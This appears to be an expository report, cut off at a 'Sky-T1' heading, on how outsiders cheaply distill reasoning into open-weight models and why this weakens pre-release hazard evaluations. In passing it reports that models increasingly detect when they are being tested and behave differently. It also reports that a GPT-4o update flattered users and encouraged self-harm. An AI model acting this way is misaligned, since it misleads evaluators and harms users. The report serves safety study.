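# Cheap addition of reasoning skill to open-weight base models by third parties, and what it means for judging their hazard

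## Base models, reasoning models and what a hazard evaluation measures

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish them, and a model whose weights anyone can download, run and change is called an open-weight model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, so open-weight models are usually not fully open source.

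Changing a model costs far less than making one. Since early 2025, people other than the developer have taken open-weight models that answer immediately and trained them to reason at length first. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *s1* with 1,000 worked examples and 26 minutes of training on 16 processors. This makes it harder to judge, before release, how dangerous an open model could be, because the people who download it may add skills the developer never trained into it.

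### Pretraining and instruct models

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model goes through an enormous body of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. Pretraining is the expensive part of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of the time it takes. Their 32-billion-parameter model, from the Allen Institute for AI, spent about 47 days in pretraining on a cluster that grew to 1,024 processors, and about 9 days in everything that followed. They put the total cost at 2.75 million dollars. An outsider who starts from the published base model does not have to pay for the pretraining, which took more than four fifths of the total time.

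Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, as an exam paper would. Testers get round this by putting a few solved examples before the question, and base models then do quite well. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 14-billion-parameter base model from the French developer Mistral correctly answered 74.9% of a set of trivia questions after five examples, and 67.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems after two. Research reviewed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model has most of its knowledge by this point. Some recent base models have also been trained on written-out reasoning, so the category is not clear-cut. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, mixed instructions and reasoning examples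 into a late phase of pretraining to prepare the model for later training.

Most people use instruct models, which follow requests. To make one, a developer starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to predict example texts token by token. For an instruct model, the examples are requests paired with good replies. This training works the same way as pretraining but uses far less text, which someone has chosen. Preference training usually follows, and it raises the probability of the kind of reply people like.

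Developers deliberately train instruct models to give short answers. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to skip intermediate reasoning because ordinary users want quick, direct replies. When Liu and colleagues tried mixing long reasoning into the training of their instruct model, its science and mathematics scores rose, but it also began to backtrack and talk to itself, which they thought unnatural in a chat model. So a published model that does not reason at length may still be able to learn to, since its developers may have chosen short answers to suit the product.

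Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights frozen. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, called matrices, and an adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns (26.2 million numbers), two thin matrices of width 16 hold about 164,000 numbers, or 0.6% as many, so training needs much less memory.

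### What the reasoning stage changes

Take an invented problem. A shop cuts the price of an 80-dollar coat by 25%, then raises the reduced price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? A model that answers directly may well produce "80 dollars", since the two changes look as if they cancel. A reasoning model writes something like this first:

> A quarter of 80 is 20, so the sale price is 60. Raising it by 25% puts the 20 back, which gives 80. Wait, the second 25% is of 60, not of 80. A quarter of 60 is 15, and 60 plus 15 is 75.

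Then it gives its answer, 75 dollars. The written steps are called the reasoning trace. They help because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can build on an intermediate result or replace it, and a hard problem gets more computation than an easy one. The steps don't always help. Bengio and colleagues mention traces that go off topic or repeat themselves.

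The reasoning stage is the training after pretraining that turns a base or instruct model into a reasoning model. One way to do it is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts problems, a program checks each final answer, and training reinforces the attempts that got the right answer, so nobody has to grade the steps. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the now common name for this method, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Its reward is a fixed amount if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

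The best-known demonstration comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, which applied the method directly to a base model. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the training compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0 (ignoring DeepSeek's second reward for correct formatting). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that succeeds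 at least occasionally.

Over the training run, the model's average score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its outputs grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had not first fine-tuned it on written examples of these behaviors.

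The other way to add reasoning skill is distillation, in which developers train a student model on reasoning traces written by a teacher model that already reasons well. They use supervised fine-tuning, the same method that trains models on chat replies. Muennighoff and colleagues did this with a Google model as the teacher. Developers often use both methods in turn. Liu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned on traces, then applied reinforcement learning, then preference training.

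### How researchers score reasoning

A model that samples its words at random can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Let the model make n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then, averaging over problems,

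$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 0.20. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to pick five attempts, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Computing 1 − 0.8⁵ from the observed accuracy of 0.2 gives 0.67 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average for k above 1.

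The number of attempts, k, can matter more than the choice of model. Chen and colleagues' code-writing model solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. But pass@k reflects what a user could achieve only if the user can tell which attempt is correct. Chen and colleagues used automatic tests for this. A version of the model with more training reached 77.5% when the tests picked among 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they used the attempt the model rated most probable. A high pass@100 is much less useful when checking an answer takes a week in a laboratory.

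Three tests come up again and again in work on adding reasoning:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students. The MAA, the association that runs it, describes 15 questions in three hours, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. There are two versions a year, so "AIME 2024" normally means 30 problems, and a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points.
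- MATH500 is a selection from a larger set that *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced: 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five grades of difficulty, with answers that a program can match exactly. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used 4,500 of the test problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Those 500 became the standard set.
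- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level. Muennighoff and colleagues cite a score of 69.7% for experts with doctorates in the relevant field.

MATH500 had little room left for improvement by early 2025, when DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 97.3%, but all three tests can still show how a reasoning stage changes a small model's performance. Liu and colleagues report 39.9% on GPQA Diamond for their 14-billion-parameter base model and 71.2% for the reasoning version, and they label the higher figure pass@16. Random guessing among four options would score 99% on a true pass@16, so the figure is probably an average over sixteen attempts, which would also fit their stated aim of reducing variance. Either way, the 31-point difference does not isolate the effect of the reasoning stage.

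All three tests consist of self-contained questions with short answers that a program can mark. Troubleshooting is different because it requires working out, from incomplete evidence, why a procedure failed and what to change. It is also closer to what worries people about misuse.

### Hazard evaluations and release

A hazard evaluation assesses, usually before release, whether a model has a capability that could materially help someone cause severe harm, especially in biology or computer security. It has four parts. The first is the capability to be evaluated, such as helping a novice past the failures that stop most novices in a laboratory. The second is a threshold, the level of that capability at which the developer will do something differently. The third is a test, such as a set of expert-written questions or an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who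 have only the internet. The fourth is a decision to publish the model, publish it with extra safeguards, or hold it back. Some developers base the threshold on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other means already allow.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. The companies did so because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

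A high score on a sound test of a dangerous skill shows that the model has the skill, but a low score may mean either that the skill is missing or that the testers didn't bring it out. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, and the value of a low score as evidence depends on how well this was done. Bengio and colleagues also caution that test conditions differ from real use, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

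The developer of a closed model can correct some mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights, which were being downloaded more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but every existing copy keeps working and anyone can pass it on. The developer cannot make people install a corrected version, and users can switch off any filter supplied alongside the weights.

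This problem gets worse for the evaluator over time, because the published weights don't change while teacher models, training methods and public collections of reasoning traces keep improving. Someone can download a model now and train it in two years on the output of a teacher that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

Many current models avoid part of the difficulty because the developer publishes its own reasoning version, which it can test. Mistral's Ministral 3 family, described in January 2026, comes in three sizes, each with a base, an instruct and a reasoning model. The reasoning models are trained from the base models. Olmo 3 also comes in all three forms.

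The difficulty remains when a developer releases only a base or instruct model, or when outsiders can improve on the developer's own reasoning training. The second case is a realistic possibility, since Ettinger and colleagues got a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think, by running their own reinforcement learning for longer, and they have published the data and code. Casper and colleagues find that many risk assessments of open models do not account for later modification.

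Suppose a developer tests an instruct model, finds it well below the threshold and publishes the weights. A month later, an outsider adds a reasoning stage and uses the resulting model. Any harm comes from this reasoning model, which the developer's score doesn't describe. Which of the two models should the evaluation have measured?

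## How reasoning is distilled into an open model

Distillation is the simpler of the two ways to add a reasoning stage. The results that established it all date from 2025. One team trained on about 800,000 examples and another on only 1,000.

### From questions to a trained student

Someone who wants to distill mathematical reasoning first collects questions from contests, textbooks or online forums, or has a model write them. Suppose one of them asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 but not by 4. The teacher answers it, and a script saves everything the teacher writes:

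> There are 166 multiples of 6 up to 1,000. I have to remove the ones that are also divisible by 4. Those are the multiples of 24, and there are 41 of them. Hmm, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6, and it isn't a multiple of 24. So I need the multiples of 12, and there are 83. 166 minus 83 is 83.

On another attempt the teacher might miss the slip about 24 and end at 125.

A program then filters the traces by comparing each final answer with the answer key. It keeps the first trace and discards the second. The first trace passes even though it contains a mistake, because the program checks only the final answer. The student therefore trains on both the mistake and its correction. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) also had the teacher retry questions it got wrong.

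The developer then fine-tunes the student model on the remaining examples, usually for one to five passes. Each example contains a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, with markers around the trace so that the student learns to use the same layout.

The last step is to test the student on problems outside its training set. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, deleted training questions that closely resembled test questions, and left four tests unused until they had settled their method. DeepSeek searched its data for runs of words that also appear in the tests, but warns in *DeepSeek-R1* that this cannot catch a paraphrased question.

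### The training objective

Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, write the objective as a formula. There are $N$ examples, each with a question $x_i$, a trace $r_i$ and an answer $y_i$. Training adjusts the student's weights, $\theta$, to make this quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(r_i, y_i \mid x_i)$$

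Here $p_\theta(r_i, y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the student, given the question, would write exactly that trace and that answer. The student writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product over tokens and its logarithm is a sum. If $z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,T_i}$ are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta(z_{i,t} \mid x_i, z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,t-1})$$

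A token the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The question's tokens add nothing because they are only context. A trace may run to 6,000 tokens and the answer to a few dozen, so nearly all of the loss comes from the trace. Whether the answer is right is not part of the formula and affects training only through the filter, whereas in reinforcement learning on checkable answers the reward depends mainly on correctness.

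Some developers instead train the student to match the teacher's full probabilities. At every position the teacher assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "there are 41 of them" the teacher gives 60% to "Hmm", 30% to "So" and 10% to "Then", and happens to pick "So". Supervised fine-tuning makes "So" more probable in the student, which gets no information about the other two. Full matching trains the student toward 60, 30 and 10 by minimizing, at each position,

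$$\sum_{v} q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

where $q(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p_\theta(v)$ is the student's. The student learns more from each token this way, but the trainer needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and normally also a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the student. Supervised fine-tuning needs only the teacher's text.

Averaged over many traces sampled from the teacher, the supervised loss equals the full-matching loss on those traces plus a constant that the student cannot affect. Sampling several traces per question therefore recovers some of the information that a single trace lacks. Hwang and colleagues describe a third variant, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the traces itself and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each step, so it gets guidance on its own mistakes.

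### Training on 800,000 examples

DeepSeek released six distilled students alongside its own reasoning model in January 2025. The reasoning traces used to train them came from an intermediate version of that model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company sampled several responses per question, kept only correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The average example had 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

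The six students came from two open-weight families, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama from Meta. Five were base models, and the largest, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was an instruct model. DeepSeek trained the students with supervised fine-tuning alone. It expected reinforcement learning to bring a substantial further gain but left that step to others. The table gives the percentage correct on one attempt. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems.

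| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | base (mathematics) | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | base (mathematics) | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | base | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | base | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | base | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
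| Llama 70B, distilled | instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | base | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | instruct | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek compared the students with GPT-4o and other well-known models, not with the models they were trained from, so these figures don't measure the size of the gain. They do show that the gain was uneven. The 7-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o by 46 points on AIME but only tied with it on GPQA Diamond, which also requires extensive knowledge of science. The training data may explain part of this, since about half of the examples were mathematics and little more than 1% were science and engineering questions outside mathematics and coding.

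The row for reinforcement learning shows how a small model did when it practiced on its own instead of being distilled. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, using mathematics, coding and science problems. The resulting model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team. The distilled version scored higher than the reinforcement learning version on all four tests, by 26 points on AIME and 7 on GPQA Diamond. In DeepSeek's early attempts with still smaller models, a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model produced longer and longer responses, began repeating themselves and made no meaningful progress on AIME. One 7-billion-parameter model that already specialized in mathematics did improve, to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its instruct version.

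This is a single comparison using the methods of early 2025, and better reinforcement learning would probably narrow the gap. The distilled student also benefited from all the reinforcement learning that had gone into its teacher. Distillation appeals to outsiders because someone else has already done that work, but the student depends on the teacher's ability. None of DeepSeek's students matched the teacher on any of these tests, and DeepSeek thinks that real advances will still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

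### Training on 1,000 examples

In the s1 project, also from January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues tested how little data would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions, generated a reasoning trace for each with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and cut the set to 1,000 examples. They selected for quality, difficulty and diversity of subject, using the length of the teacher's trace as one measure of difficulty. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the results show what the examples add to an instruct model, whereas DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student started from a base model.

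| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1.1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On AIME 2024, fine-tuning raised the number of solved problems from 8 of 30 to 15, and budget forcing, a way of controlling the length of the reasoning, raised it to 17. DeepSeek's student, trained on 800 times as much data, solved about five more. The gap was small on the other two tests.

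Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other subsets to check whether the selection mattered. Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for the chosen set. Sampling evenly across subjects, without regard to difficulty, gave 26.7%, no better than the instruct model before this training. Using the 1,000 longest traces gave 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, slightly above the chosen set's 57.6%, but scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, 92.8% on MATH500 and 58.1% on GPQA Diamond, which is statistically indistinguishable from the results for the chosen 1,000.

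The evidence that careful selection helps is good on AIME and weak elsewhere. On GPQA Diamond, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the chosen set and each alternative includes zero. Training on the random 1,000 examples still raised the number of AIME problems solved from 8 to 11, so an outsider who selects carelessly loses only part of the gain.

Changing the teacher model made a larger difference on one test than on the others. For s1.1, the team kept the same method. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that traces from DeepSeek-R1 replaced those from Gemini. According to the model card published by the team's account, simplescaling, the score on AIME 2024 did not change, and scores on MATH500 and GPQA Diamond rose modestly. The score on the first AIME paper of 2025 rose from 26.7% to 60.0%. That paper has only 15 problems, so the increase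 is from 4 correct answers to 9, but the contest took place after the team had chosen its training questions.

Other researchers have since repeated the result. Hwang and colleagues trained the same instruct model on the s1.1 data and got 64.4% on AIME 2024, 94.1% on MATH500 and 62.0% on GPQA Diamond. They also trained a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the same 1,000 examples, and it averaged 63.9% over the three tests, so the method does not need to start from an instruct model. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that so few examples are enough because the ability to reason is already present after pretraining.

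### Forcing a model to stop or to continue

Budget forcing is applied after training, when the model runs. A program counts the tokens in the reasoning trace and, at a chosen limit, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. If the model starts to end its reasoning before then, the program suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecks its work and sometimes corrects it.

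Muennighoff and colleagues found that making the model continue by adding "Wait" twice raised its AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 53.3%, a gain of one problem, and its GPQA Diamond score from 57.6% to 59.6%, a gain of four questions. Its MATH500 score did not change. Making it continue without adding a word lowered two of the three scores. The AIME gains levelled off after six forced continuations, and forcing more could send the model into a loop.

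Later studies have mostly found limited or no benefit from the extending half of the method. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and on most problems barely changed the answer. Longer reasoning appeared to help in such experiments mostly because cutting a model off early makes it worse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) found that the accuracy of two of DeepSeek's small student models peaked after two forced continuations. In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), forcing lengthened the average trace from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens while accuracy fell steadily, often because the extra text overwrote useful partial work. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested a model trained with reinforcement learning under a fixed length limit and found that forcing added about 2,600 tokens per problem with no further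 gain in accuracy.

Fine-tuning accounts for seven of the nine extra AIME problems s1 solved, so budget forcing is a small part of what it achieved. The part of budget forcing that makes a model stop reasoning is still useful, because it gets a best guess from a model that would otherwise loop until it filled its context window.

### Choosing questions, answers and teachers

DeepSeek and the s1 team each used their own judgment to decide how to build a training set. Guha and colleagues tested such choices one by one, in more than 1,000 controlled experiments. For each option, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science. Like the s1 team, they started from an instruct model.

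The source of the questions had a large effect. Among 27 sources of coding questions, the best gave an average score of 38.8 and the worst 21.6. Whether people or models had written the questions mattered little. The best model-written set of mathematics questions gave 58.8 on the mathematics tests, and the best human-written set gave 58.5. A mixture of the two best coding sources scored 41.3, but widening it to the top sixteen lowered the score to 36.4. Hard questions helped, as they had in s1. Keeping the questions that a model rated as difficult, or answered at length, raised the average by 4 to 6 points over a random choice.

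For the same total number of examples, the student learned about as well from sixteen answers to each of a few questions as from one answer to each of many. This makes it much easier to build a large training set, since someone who has run out of good questions can ask the teacher the same ones again and get sixteen times as many examples.

Filtering the answers did not help. In mathematics, training on a set that a model had checked for errors gave an average score of 40.0, while training on a random selection of the same size gave 41.6. None of the other filters clearly beat training on everything. A capable teacher model's wrong answers still contain many sound steps, which may be why training on them does so little harm. Third parties can therefore distill reasoning without an answer key, including in subjects where none exists.

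QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, was the best teacher, although DeepSeek-R1 scores 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. With mathematics questions, students of QwQ-32B averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for students of R1 and 30.6 for students of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. A teacher's test scores are therefore a poor guide to how good its students will be, and a trainer has to try different teachers to find out which works best.

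Guha and colleagues combined the winning choices in a set of 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics. The resulting student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 53.7% on GPQA Diamond. The team measured 33.2% on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, which gives OpenThinker3-7B a lead of 20.5 points. But DeepSeek reported 49.1% for the same student, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points. Test settings can evidently change a score by more than the improvement being studied, so comparisons within one team's experiments are much more reliable than comparisons between teams.

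These results also limit what one can conclude from s1. An earlier 7-billion-parameter student from the same line of work was trained on 17,000 examples and scored 14.3% on AIME 2024. Its successors scored 29.3% with 114,000 examples and 60.7% with about a million. The question sources also changed, so the amount of data is not the only cause. Still, a small model seems to need far more than the 1,000 examples that were enough for a 32-billion-parameter model.

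### Which parts of a trace matter

All of these projects trained on whole traces. Two studies from 2026 examined how much of a trace the student model needs, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Hwang and colleagues cut traces at their paragraph breaks and trained students on different portions. The table gives the average over AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Student and data | Whole trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
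|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1 data | 73.5 | 73.7 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 OpenThoughts examples | 65.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 OpenThoughts examples | 59.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 60.0 |

Dropping the middle of each trace, about 20% of all tokens, did not harm any of the three student models. The middle tends to contain repeated checks and abandoned attempts, while the beginning sets up the problem and the end settles the answer. Hwang and colleagues also found that models attend mostly to the beginning and end of a trace when they write the answer. When a model rewrote the middle in its own words, the original answer became very slightly more predictable, but when it rewrote either end, the answer became slightly less predictable.

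The improvement over whole traces is only one or two points, and for the largest student it comes mainly from AIME, where the difference is between one and two problems. It is safer to conclude that the middle of a trace is dispensable than that removing it makes a better student. It still matters which steps are kept, since keeping randomly chosen ones lowered the 8-billion-parameter student's average on the s1.1 data from 63.9 to 58.2.

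Griot and colleagues shortened traces much further. Two large teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120b, each generated about 283,000 correct traces. Two other models then cut every trace to its essential steps, leaving between 9% and 21% of the original length. The team trained four students, with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, on the raw and the compressed traces, using both full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters for most of them. The main comparison consisted of 48 training runs.

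Students trained on raw traces had the highest overall accuracy in every comparison. With the Qwen teacher and full fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6% with raw traces, and 83.4% and 81.7% with the two kinds of compressed trace. Compression reduced accuracy most in medicine, where traces are dense with facts and contain little that can be cut. But the compressed sets contained only 12% to 30% as many training tokens, and the students trained on them produced reasoning that was 3 to 19 times shorter. Every run went through its data once, so the students given raw traces also trained on more tokens, which may explain some of their advantage.

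To separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of length, Griot and colleagues also trained students on raw traces cut off at the length of the shorter compressed version. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, these truncated traces were clearly worse than compressed ones. For the 9-billion and 20-billion-parameter students, they were about as good as the more heavily compressed version. Training only on answers, with no reasoning, did worst. The 9-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 78.1% with low-rank adapters but only 55.0% with full fine-tuning, after which it rarely stopped generating text.

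The two studies are compatible because Hwang and colleagues removed a fifth of the text and left the remaining wording alone, while Griot and colleagues removed between 79% and 91% and replaced the wording. When Hwang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compress the s1.1 traces, the 32-billion-parameter student's average fell from 73.5 to 60.1. Much of what a student learns from a trace appears to come from the teacher's own way of working through a problem, which a summary loses. An outsider can still train a good student from incomplete traces. A student trained only on summaries will be weaker, although in Griot and colleagues' tests it kept up to 96% of the accuracy.

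### What distilled students get wrong

Distilled students write too much because they copy the length of their training examples along with the reasoning. Griot and colleagues found that students of every size produced reasoning about as long as the traces they learned from. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, students trained on raw traces hit the limit on 0.6% to 15.4% of questions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student was the worst affected. It did better in mathematics when trained on compressed traces (70.2% against 67.1%) because it then reached an answer before the limit. A tester who sets a tight token limit will therefore underestimate what a distilled model can do.

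Reasoning models can also get stuck repeating themselves. Some of s1's traces ran into endless loops, which is one reason budget forcing includes a way to stop the reasoning. DeepSeek found that long-reasoning models repeat themselves more when they always pick the most probable next token, so it tested its models with some randomness in the choice. Griot and colleagues didn't add randomness, so the models they trained on raw traces may have looped more often than necessary, and the true advantage of raw traces could be larger than reported.

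Training on reasoning can also weaken other abilities, although the losses so far are small. Hwang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base before and after distillation on whole traces. Its coding score on LiveCodeBench rose from 4.3% to 38.4%. Its score fell from 73.2% to 72.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 37.1% to 32.6% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

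The method is weakest with very small students. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did fairly well on mathematics but scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. In Griot and colleagues' runs, the 0.8-billion-parameter student scored at most 57.7% overall, while the 9-billion-parameter student from the same family reached 86.6% with the same data. One version of the small student failed to stop on 23% of questions, even though its typical output was short. The small student still gained from the traces. With low-rank adapters, it scored 39.0% after training on answers alone and 52.8% after training on raw traces.

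## What "cheap" covers and what it leaves out

When people call a reasoning stage cheap, they usually mean the cost of computing time for the final training run. The project cost also includes failed runs, the teacher model's output, data selection and staff. The inherited cost is what other organizations had already spent on the base model and the teacher. The usage cost is the price of running the finished model. Different people pay these four costs, which can differ by a factor of many thousands.

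### The final run of s1

Muennighoff and colleagues report that the final training run of s1 took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia processor.

$$16 \times \frac{26}{60} \approx 6.9 \text{ processor-hours}$$

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026. At that price, the run costs about $20. Simon Willison's weblog passed on a figure of $6, but that would require a rental price of $0.87 an hour.

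A standard rule for estimating training computation gives a check on the reported time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the model went through them five times, which makes 23.5 million. With 32 billion parameters, the total is

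$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.35 \times 10^{7}) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

An H100 can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the numerical precision the team used. That comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in 6.9 hours, so the run used about 18% of the processors' capacity. This is low but believable for a short run, in which processors spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. A result above 100% would have meant one of the reported figures was wrong.

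The same rule gives an estimate for pretraining. Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens to pretrain its Qwen2.5 models. If the 32-billion-parameter version went through all of them once, it needed

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

Pretraining took about 770,000 times as much computation as s1's final run. The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio is 18 trillion tokens to 23.5 million. Each pass over DeepSeek's much larger set of 4.3 billion tokens would add only 0.024% to the pretraining computation.

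### An earlier estimate

Researchers had noticed this imbalance before anyone was distilling long reasoning traces. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it to use a web browser or having it choose among many candidate answers. The one-time computing cost was typically under 1% of the original training cost, and sometimes under 0.01%.

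To compare the benefits, they asked how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If enhancing a model trained with computation $C$ makes it score as well as an unenhanced model trained with $C'$, the "compute-equivalent gain" is $C'/C$. Most of the methods they studied had a gain above 5. The method closest to reasoning distillation, training a small model on a larger model's detailed explanations, had a gain of about 10. It cost about 2.5% as much as the original training, which made it one of the more expensive methods on their list.

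Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also left out labor costs. A gain of 10 on one benchmark doesn't mean the model is as good in general as one trained with ten times the computation. A small percentage can still be a lot of money. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation behind GPT-4, and 1% of that is $500,000. But their main point has held up: far more people can afford to improve a finished model than to pretrain one. For this reason they suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers take protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous.

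### Sky-T1

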